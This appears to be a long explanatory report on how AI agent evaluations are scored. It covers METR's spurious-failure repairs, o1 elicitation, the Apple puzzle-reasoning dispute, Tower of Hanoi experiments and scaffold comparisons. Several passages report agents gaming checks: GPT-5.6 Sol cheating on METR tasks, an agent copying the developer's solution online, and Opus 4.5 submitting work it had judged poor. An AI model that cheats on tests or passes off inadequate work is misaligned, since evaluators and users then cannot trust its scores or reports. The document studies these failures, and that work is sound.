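METR also labelled each mistake by type. Bad reasoning accounted for 43 of the 152, flawed plans for 25, and answers submitted too early for 18. Another 15 were bad code, and 12 were misreadings of tool output. In one of the spurious failures, GPT-4o filled a command with so much blank space that the agent broke, and METR noted that the scaffold could easily have caught the error.

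Most cases need more judgement, because calling a mistake spurious means predicting that someone could fix it easily, and METR tested that prediction for almost none of the 78. The method also records only one mistake per run, so a run whose worst mistake was easy to fix may have contained another that would have made it fail anyway.

METR checked the prediction in one small experiment. GPT-4o sometimes jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support, often just before submitting an answer. In one hacking exercise, it laid out a plan for decrypting a secret message, then submitted an invented answer without following the plan. METR took ten failed runs with this kind of mistake, from five tasks. It rewound each run to the mistake, had GPT-4o generate several possible next actions, picked the first one without the mistake, and let the run continue. It repeated this whenever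 the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if the runs had been independent, 4 successes out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, and runs that share a task are not independent. METR also chose a type of failure that it expected to be among the easiest to fix, in tasks where it knew spurious failures were likely, so the success rate for spurious failures in general could well be lower.

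The experiment also lacked a comparison group. Some of the ten runs might have succeeded by chance if METR had rewound them and let them continue without any filtering. In addition, a person did the filtering. METR argued that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, could do it instead, since it recognised the unsupported step in all 20 cases METR tried. But the mistake seems to have been present in all of those cases. A checker that objected to every step would also have scored 20 out of 20, and it would have been useless in a scaffold.

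On the other hand, 4 in 10 may understate what the full procedure would achieve. Three of the six runs that still failed did so because GPT-4o repeated much the same action until it ran out of tokens. The guidelines list repetitive behaviour as spurious, so a tester who followed them strictly would have repaired these runs too, and some might then have passed.

### The effect on a score

Suppose that an agent passes a share p of its runs, that a share s of its failures are spurious, and that a share r of those would become passes after repair. Then:

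adjusted score = p + (1 − p) × s × r

If an agent passed 40% of its tasks and its failures divided up as GPT-4o's did, 60 of every 100 runs would fail, and about 31 of those failures would be spurious.

| Spurious failures that become passes | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 4 in 10, as in the repair experiment | 52% |
| Half | 55% |
| All | 71% |

The same runs can therefore give any score from 40% to 71%, depending almost entirely on r, which METR had estimated from ten runs. Using that estimate's confidence interval instead of the single figure gives a range of 44% to 63%. The score also depends on how failures are classified, so if a stricter reader moved 20 of GPT-4o's 78 spurious failures into the "real" class, the highest score in the table would fall from 71% to 63%.

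The 71% figure is the sensible starting point for judging how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model is, because attackers can fix easy problems. The 40% figure is the starting point for judging reliability, since even easily fixed failures count until someone fixes them.

### o1-preview and o1

METR's next evaluations showed how much a score can depend on whether a scaffold suits the model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to the model's safety report, OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR got access to an early version on 26 August and to o1-preview itself on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September.

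In METR's usual scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from its environment, but it looked better than those models at planning, suggesting corrections and writing code in one go. So METR built a scaffold around these strengths, in which o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The new agent did about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in the usual scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the usual scaffold was a particularly bad fit for o1-preview.

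However, the new agent also used other models and could weigh several options at each step, so not all of the gain came from o1-preview itself. Still, anyone who had stopped after the first scaffold would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was worse at this kind of work than its predecessor.

METR believed it had still underestimated o1-preview and that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits. It reported that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini had not exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

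METR saw the same pattern in December with o1, when it tested a version that OpenAI had saved before finishing training. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that this version seemed to do worse than a public model in the simple scaffold. In a slightly adapted scaffold, which included choosing among six options at each step, it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

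METR again declined to treat its result as a good upper bound. The score had jumped after the first attempts at tailoring, and most of the remaining failures looked fixable, so there was no reason to think that the tailoring was complete. METR also didn't know which formats OpenAI had used to teach o1 to call tools. Barnes had warned Filan some months earlier that the wrong format can confuse a model so much that it seems far less intelligent than it is. (By 2025 METR was putting such questions to developers, and METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising its confidence in its results.)

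The 51% for GPT-4o and 70% for o1 are shares of each model's failures, so the rise doesn't show that o1 had more spurious failures. The share goes up whenever real failures fall faster than spurious ones. Suppose an agent has 40 real and 40 spurious failures in every 100 runs, and a better model has 12 real and 28 spurious. The spurious share rises from 50% to 70%, although there are fewer failures of both kinds. A high share mainly indicates that there is a lot left to gain from elicitation.

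The 70% figure alarmed some readers. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called METR's results "rather scary" and accused OpenAI of failing to draw out the model's abilities properly. Mowshowitz reasoned that if 70% of failures were essentially spurious, removing even some of them would be a big leap, and that problems with tool formats would be very easy to fix.

Lawrence Chan, who worked on the evaluation at METR, replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad. Chan estimated that in experiments with earlier models, only about half of the issues METR called spurious had been fixable with a little effort. If 70% of the failures are spurious for the hypothetical agent that passes 40% of its tasks, its adjusted score is 82% if every spurious failure becomes a pass and 61% if half do. Chan's estimate, which came from experience rather than a controlled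 experiment, is close to the 4 in 10 from the repair experiment. The two figures measure slightly different things, because an agent can still fail a task after someone has fixed the issue that first made it fail.

Chan agreed with the larger worry and, like Gwern in 2020, held that elicitation can prove that a model can do something but rarely, if ever, that it can't. Proving that it can't would require testers to try as hard as anyone will after release, which Chan thought almost never happens, because far more people use a model than test it. Scaffolds such as AIDE had already improved o1-preview's coding substantially since its release. Chan suggested giving testers an advantage over later users, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. OpenAI had done this in some of its biology tests, but Chan said substantial advantages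 of this kind were rare.

### Passes that the model did not earn

So far every correction has raised the score, but a score can also be too high if a bug gives full marks to a wrong answer or the model has memorised the solution. METR calls these cases spurious successes in its guidelines, and made them harder to exclude than spurious failures. Under the guidelines, testers should change a task and rerun it only if the agent or task code has a clear bug that makes the task differ from its description, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than the first group did. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, testers need more than a suspiciously high score. They need specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages from a published solution.

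A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and METR worried that it might get one by dismissing inconvenient successes as spurious. The unequal rules push scores upwards, which is safer when judging danger but wrong when deciding whether to rely on the model's work.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked into that second question using 18 real issues, which are requests for a repair or a new feature, from two large open-source software projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR scored its code automatically, using tests that the original developers had written and that the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt by hand for each of 15 issues. All 15 attempts, including the four that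 had passed the automatic tests, needed substantial further work before the project could accept them. The table gives the share of attempts with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
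| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing attempts clearly should have failed, because its main function was wrong and the tests missed the error. The other three did what the tests measured but fell short of standards the tests did not cover. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing attempt up to standard, about a third of the time it took to do the work from scratch. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online.

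Some of the problems that the reviewers found might be spurious failures by METR's 2024 definition. The agent's prompt did not mention the project's documentation, and adding a line about it might have helped. METR suggested that project-specific instructions with good examples could narrow the gap. The formatting errors are harder to blame on the prompt, because it told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had. METR also cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the study was small. Both projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

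A larger study fixed several of these weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents to 95 tasks, without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic scoring. METR also included 47 contributions by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR measured the agents against 68% instead of 100%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's attempts, its adjusted score would be 50%.

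After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI contributions that had passed the automatic tests. The agents scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged their work than when automatic tests did. METR also checked a small sample of contributions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. On this benchmark, then, the automatic tests accepted bad work far more often than they rejected good work, at least by the maintainers' standards.

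METR still did not blame the models. It noted that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and it thought better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which presents its main statistic, warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

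A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an agent completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, leaving out spurious failures raised this estimate only modestly, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes. Unearned passes mattered far more in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and caught it cheating on some tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable for horizons as long as the second figure. Neither figure shows what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating, because an agent that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it properly.

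## Apple's puzzle tests and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

People who defend a model after a bad result often argue, in effect, that its failures were spurious in METR's sense. That was the main reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four logic puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, without changing its rules.

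| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
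| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" mostly compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked the moves in order. In the Tower of Hanoi, it accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary, but a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

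On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds scored zero at large sizes. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, they mostly collapsed at three pairs.

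The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less, although most runs were far from the token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solving algorithm in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

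The best-known reply was a short comment called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Its listed authors were Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, and Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy. The comment raised three objections: long Hanoi solutions might not fit within the models' output limits, the scoring could not distinguish a failure of reasoning from a practical decision to stop, and some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. RCR Wireless at first presented the comment as Anthropic's official answer, in an article titled *Anthropic fires back*, and had to print a correction.

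Lawsen then explained that the comment was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire", but realised he had "messed up" after a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The Decoder adds that Lawsen said the comment was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment for this reason and held that Apple's result still looked basically correct. The comment's three objections could still be valid even though it was written as a joke, and readers can check them for themselves.

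### Output limits and deliberate stops

Suppose that writing down one move takes 10 tokens. The table shows how much of the 64,000-token limit a complete Hanoi solution would use.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

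So at most 12 disks fit. In practice the limit was a little lower, because the prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their working. A model that wrote the list once there and once in its answer could fit at most 11 disks. But with eight disks, where accuracy had already collapsed or was about to, a model could have written out the solution 25 times.

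The position of the errors also counts against the objection. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks, around move 100. Running out of tokens would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move near the beginning. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to move seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, the 23rd broke the rules, and the next 40 were also invalid. At move 63 it reported that it had finished, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

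The objection is right about the tallest towers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *give me a reason ing model*, also complained that the harder puzzles needed more reasoning than the models had room for. In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers of more than 12 disks. This shortened the part of their graph where accuracy was zero, but accuracy still collapsed at the same number of disks.

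The second objection, about scoring, has the same strengths and weaknesses. According to the comment, some models wrote that a full list would be too long. Stopping for this reason is different from making an illegal move, and testers should count the two separately. Lawrence Chan of METR gave a similar explanation for the shrinking amount of working. Chan argued that the models had recognised that writing out thousands of moves by hand was a bad idea, which was "evidence of good judgment". In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan accused the Apple team of overlooking mundane explanations in favour of the grand hypothesis they were testing. Chan's explanation is plausible with 15 disks, but with eight the answer is only a few pages long, and many of the failures were illegal moves.

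Both the comment and Chan pointed out that models could write a program that solves the puzzle, even at sizes where they couldn't list the moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning rather than obtain the answer, like a teacher who makes students integrate by hand. This part of the dispute is about whether to test models with tools. A user whose chatbot can run code can solve a 15-disk tower. The Apple team measured what the models could do without tools, and Chan asked why anyone should care about that when the products people use include them. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, took the same practical view, while Marcus was interested in whether language models alone could lead to general intelligence.

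A model that can write the program knows a method, though perhaps only from memory, but it may not be able to carry the method out. That is why the experiment that supplied the algorithm in the prompt matters, though its evidence is weaker than it looks. The Hanoi algorithm was recursive. Moving eight disks requires first moving seven out of the way, which requires first moving six, and so on. Someone following it on paper has to remember which of many nested steps they are in. When critics suggested that the models already knew this algorithm, so that supplying it added nothing, Shojaee and colleagues pointed to Checker Jumping, where supplying an algorithm didn't help either. But that algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to do the whole search.

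### Puzzles with no solution

The third objection is correct. With a three-person boat, River Crossing can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. With a four-person boat, any number of pairs can cross. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for every larger number, so the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. Only a list of moves could pass, so a model that proved there was no solution would also have failed.

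Apple's researchers dropped these puzzles from the revised version too, explaining that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs because it then needs a boat for four. This understates the problem, because the puzzles were impossible with the smaller boat used in the tests. However, the researchers were right that their main finding on River Crossing still holds, since the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

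They also print part of an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the puzzle with just two pairs. Three times Claude rejected a legal plan as breaking the rules. It then settled on a plan whose third crossing did break them, by bringing the second agent over to an actor whose own agent was on the other bank. The instructions included a correct solution to the two-pair puzzle as a formatting example, so Claude could have copied it. This is only one attempt, but the failure is hard to blame on the prompt.

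Another example in the paper is easier to blame on the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues use it to illustrate "overthinking", in which a model finds the answer early and keeps reasoning. Claude solved a two-disk tower puzzle at once, then went over the same solution six more times. In two of those passes, it tried to interpret the description of the goal, which seems to be missing the number of the bottom disk.

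In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same prompts as Apple's team had used, and ran each puzzle ten times. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle on which the models Apple tested had collapsed. Since the prompts were so similar, Gemini was most likely better at the puzzle, which suggests that the earlier failures were due to limits of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

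The replication's most striking result was that Gemini also reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The puzzle is much easier than it sounds, because with four seats no actor ever has to leave their agent. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini did worst with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Both of those puzzles are solvable, and both were also in Apple's test.

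### How small errors add up

A fourth explanation for the Hanoi collapse needs neither a token limit nor a breakdown in reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the tower without a mistake with probability:

p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 8% | 77% |
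| 10 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | Effectively zero | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate is enough to produce a sudden collapse. Greenblatt made the related point that people would make mistakes too. The Apple team checked whether random sampling was to blame by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. But a model can still make mistakes at temperature 0, and a longer list of moves gives it more opportunities to make them.

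A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing the first error came as early as move 4.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the token objection on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the resulting position, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

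They concluded that output limits were only part of the problem, and that the models are intrinsically weak on complex puzzles. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain, because splitting the answer into pieces doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right. However the testers divided up an eight-disk tower, a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve it 8% of the time and would fail all ten attempts almost half the time.

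Their data do count somewhat against Chan's explanation for the shrinking amount of working. Gemini wrote less per request on the tallest towers, even though no request asked for thousands of moves. (Failed runs ended early, though, so their averages come mostly from the opening moves, which may need less thought.)

### Twenty disks, one move at a time

If small errors are the problem, correcting each one before the next move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) with a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that doesn't write long working before it answers. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the position after it. Their software put that position in the next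 request.

For every move the software collected several answers and held a vote, which ended when one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right move with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives the following.

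| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and completed the tower without an error. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. A few positions were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To make the errors more independent, the software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since about a tenth of the model's long answers were wrong.

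Before the full run, they had measured error rates for single moves on towers of different heights, and the rates did not change noticeably as the towers grew. This is strong evidence that a move is no harder in a tall tower than in a short one for a model that already has a strategy and the current position. The result fits an accumulation of errors better than a breakdown in reasoning at a certain size.

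### Who solved the tower

GPT-4.1 mini made every move, but people chose the strategy, split the task into single moves and designed the voting. Tower of Hanoi set-ups differ in how much of this work testers did for the model.

| Set-up | Source of the strategy | Moves per request | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard prompt | Model | All | None | Collapse from 7 or 8 disks |
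| Shojaee and colleagues, with algorithm | Testers | All | None | Collapse at about the same size |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Model | A fixed number | None | Consistent failure from about 8 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Testers | One | Voting, discarding odd answers | 20 disks solved |

Neither supplying an algorithm nor splitting up the answer was enough. The experiments used different models and algorithms, so they can't show exactly how much each kind of help contributed, but the earlier table gives a rough idea of what voting added. Without voting, a model working one move at a time with 99.9% accuracy per move would finish a ten-disk tower about a third of the time and a 15-disk tower almost never.

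The supplied strategy removed much of the problem-solving. A well-known method for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Anyone who knows the position and the previous move can follow this without planning ahead, and so can a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish insight, which is working out how to solve a problem, from execution, which is following the solution through, and say that their experiment isolates execution. They also say that models suggest this strategy most often when none is supplied, so the models deserve some credit for insight too.

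It seems fairest to credit the whole system with solving the tower and the model with performing a single step very reliably. The Apple team had asked whether a model could work out a full solution from the rules on its own, and the 20-disk run doesn't answer that. It does refute a broader reading of their result, that systems built from language models can't carry out long chains of exact steps. A company could use the same approach for a long, routine task that its staff already know how to divide, but the run provides much less evidence about problems that nobody knows how to divide.

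Assigning credit therefore depends mainly on whether models can divide problems themselves. Meyerson and colleagues began to test this with a version in which some copies of the model split a problem in two, others vote on the proposed splits, and others solve the pieces. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. If this worked on unfamiliar problems, the model would deserve much of the credit that now belongs to the designers.

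Researchers continued to use the Tower of Hanoi to test execution in 2026. One prompt in *LEAD* (2026), a paper on errors in long reasoning, gives the model a position partway through the puzzle and states that it need not solve the whole thing. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) has a ten-disk version that requires only the first 30 moves and supplies a rule for finding each one. When the move's number is written in binary, the place of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Only the five smallest disks move in the first 30 moves, and the answer takes about 300 tokens.

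The token limit, an impossible puzzle or the lack of a strategy can't explain a model's failure on this test. The test also scrambles the disks' names, so the third-smallest is called 8 and the fourth-smallest is called 4. This makes it harder for a model to recite a solution from memory, but it also adds a lookup to every move, so a model could follow the rule perfectly and still fail by naming the wrong disk.

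## The same model in different scaffolds

Meyerson and colleagues built their software for a single puzzle, but most agents run in general-purpose scaffolds, and testers can choose among dozens of them. If the choice of scaffold changes a model's score by 20 or 30 points, a failure in one scaffold is poor evidence about the model.

### Three designs

Suppose a spreadsheet lists a cinema's ticket sales by film title, and an agent has to work out how many tickets the cinema sold for films by the winner of the 2010 Oscar for best director.

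The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a loop. The model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next action. On this task, the model might search the web for the winner (Kathryn Bigelow), open the spreadsheet, notice that it doesn't name any directors, look up a list of Bigelow's films, and run a short program to add up the right rows. The loop has no separate check at the end, so if the model overlooks a film, it may well submit the wrong total.

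In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without using any tools. The scaffold then runs the model again as the executor, with a fresh context that includes the plan, and lets it use tools. The plan might be to find the director's name, filter the spreadsheet by director and add up the sales. If the spreadsheet has no column for directors, the planner can't discover this because it can't open the file, so the executor has to repair the plan or get stuck. But when the plan is good, the executor is less likely to stray from the task.

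A third design divides the work among several roles, all played by the same model with different instructions. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a version in which a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater judges the answer. If the actor has overlooked a film, the rater can send the answer back with a reason, and the planner revises the plan. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR first developed for o1-preview, the rating happens before each action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. If one actor proposed adding up the sales without running code and another proposed running a program, the raters would probably pick the program.

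### Five models on GAIA

Starace compared ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In every scaffold, five models each made three attempts at each of 53 level 1 questions and 86 harder level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace registered the predictions and the design in advance.

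The table gives the percentage of level 2 attempts that succeeded, excluding runs spoiled by a software bug. The gap is the difference between a model's success rates in its best and worst scaffolds. Starace calculated it before rounding the rates.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap if spoiled runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
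| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored higher than GPT-5.5 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. But anyone who tested Opus in ReAct and GPT-5.5 in either of the two scaffolds other than ReAct would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

Starace predicted that the three strongest models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would depend less on the scaffold than Sonnet and Haiku. At level 1 they did, with gaps of 3 to 6 points against 13 for Sonnet and 25 for Haiku. At level 2 Opus had the largest gap, and Starace rejected the prediction. The table seems to support a milder verdict, since only Opus broke the pattern. Gemini and GPT-5.5 still had smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku after the spoiled runs were excluded. Starace offers two explanations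 for Opus, and the data fit both. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or the level 1 questions may have been so easy for Opus that no scaffold could raise its score much.

A more serious problem with the 28-point figure is that ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept its default one, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Opus's score differed by only one point between the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, so most of its 28 points could be due to the browser.

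With the tools held equal, two models still showed clear differences between scaffolds. Haiku did 26 points worse with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini did 11 points better. This is the study's best evidence that a scaffold can suit one model and not another.

The bug affected only Claude models, and only outside ReAct. Anthropic's service had started returning an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, which ended 314 runs. These included 43 of Opus's 258 runs at level 2 with planner-actor-rater and 53 of 258 with planner-then-executor. Counting all the affected runs as failures gives the 14-point gap. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, these failures would be spurious and testers could count them as passes, which would make the gap 31 points. Leaving them out, as Starace prefers, assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the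 other runs. That is doubtful, because the bug tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's context. This trimming happens in long runs, which may involve hard questions.

Starace also planned, in the registration, to leave reasoning on, but ran every model with it off because its cost had been unpredictable in pilot runs. A model that plans in its own reasoning may gain less from a separate planner, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use. GAIA's answers to these questions are also public, and some models may have memorised a few. That would inflate the scores but wouldn't obviously favour one scaffold.

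Starace expected planning first to help with questions that came with a document, but with the spoiled runs excluded, none of ten comparisons supported this, and there were only 16 such questions. ReAct, usually the least accurate scaffold at level 2, also made the most tool calls. It averaged 22 per attempt, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, though clicking through pages in a browser may account for some of the 22.

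### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which they have tuned for their own models. METR uses the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe for most of its time horizon measurements, and many people suspected that the commercial products would do much better. In February 2026 METR reported a comparison on the same tasks of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

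METR then used bootstrapping to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. It drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with some tasks repeated and others left out, recalculated both time horizons, and repeated this many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

The first figure means that Claude Code was ahead in about half of the resamples. It doesn't mean that Claude Code solved half the tasks, or that it won on half of them. The second figure means that Triframe was ahead in roughly 85% of resamples, which leans towards METR's scaffold but falls short of the 97.5% that researchers would usually want before calling it better. Neither percentage shows how far ahead a scaffold was.

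They also don't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. In January METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Giving both scaffolds the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty, but METR could still have missed a moderate advantage for either. METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

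METR looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial products' scores. It read records of tasks where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, it also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. The results may still understate the products, because METR's versions of them were "still rough around the edges", and GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specially for Codex, might have done better there than GPT-5 did.

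The records also contained some odd behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, such as saving its changes, although there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In another task it had a limited number of queries, and in several runs it used most of them in an automatic script that didn't print the results.

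### What leaderboards show

METR tested only two models, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes scores and costs for dozens of models on nine benchmarks, with two or three scaffolds for each. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses HAL's data on 18 models to examine what happens when a model moves from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to another, usually one designed for the benchmark.

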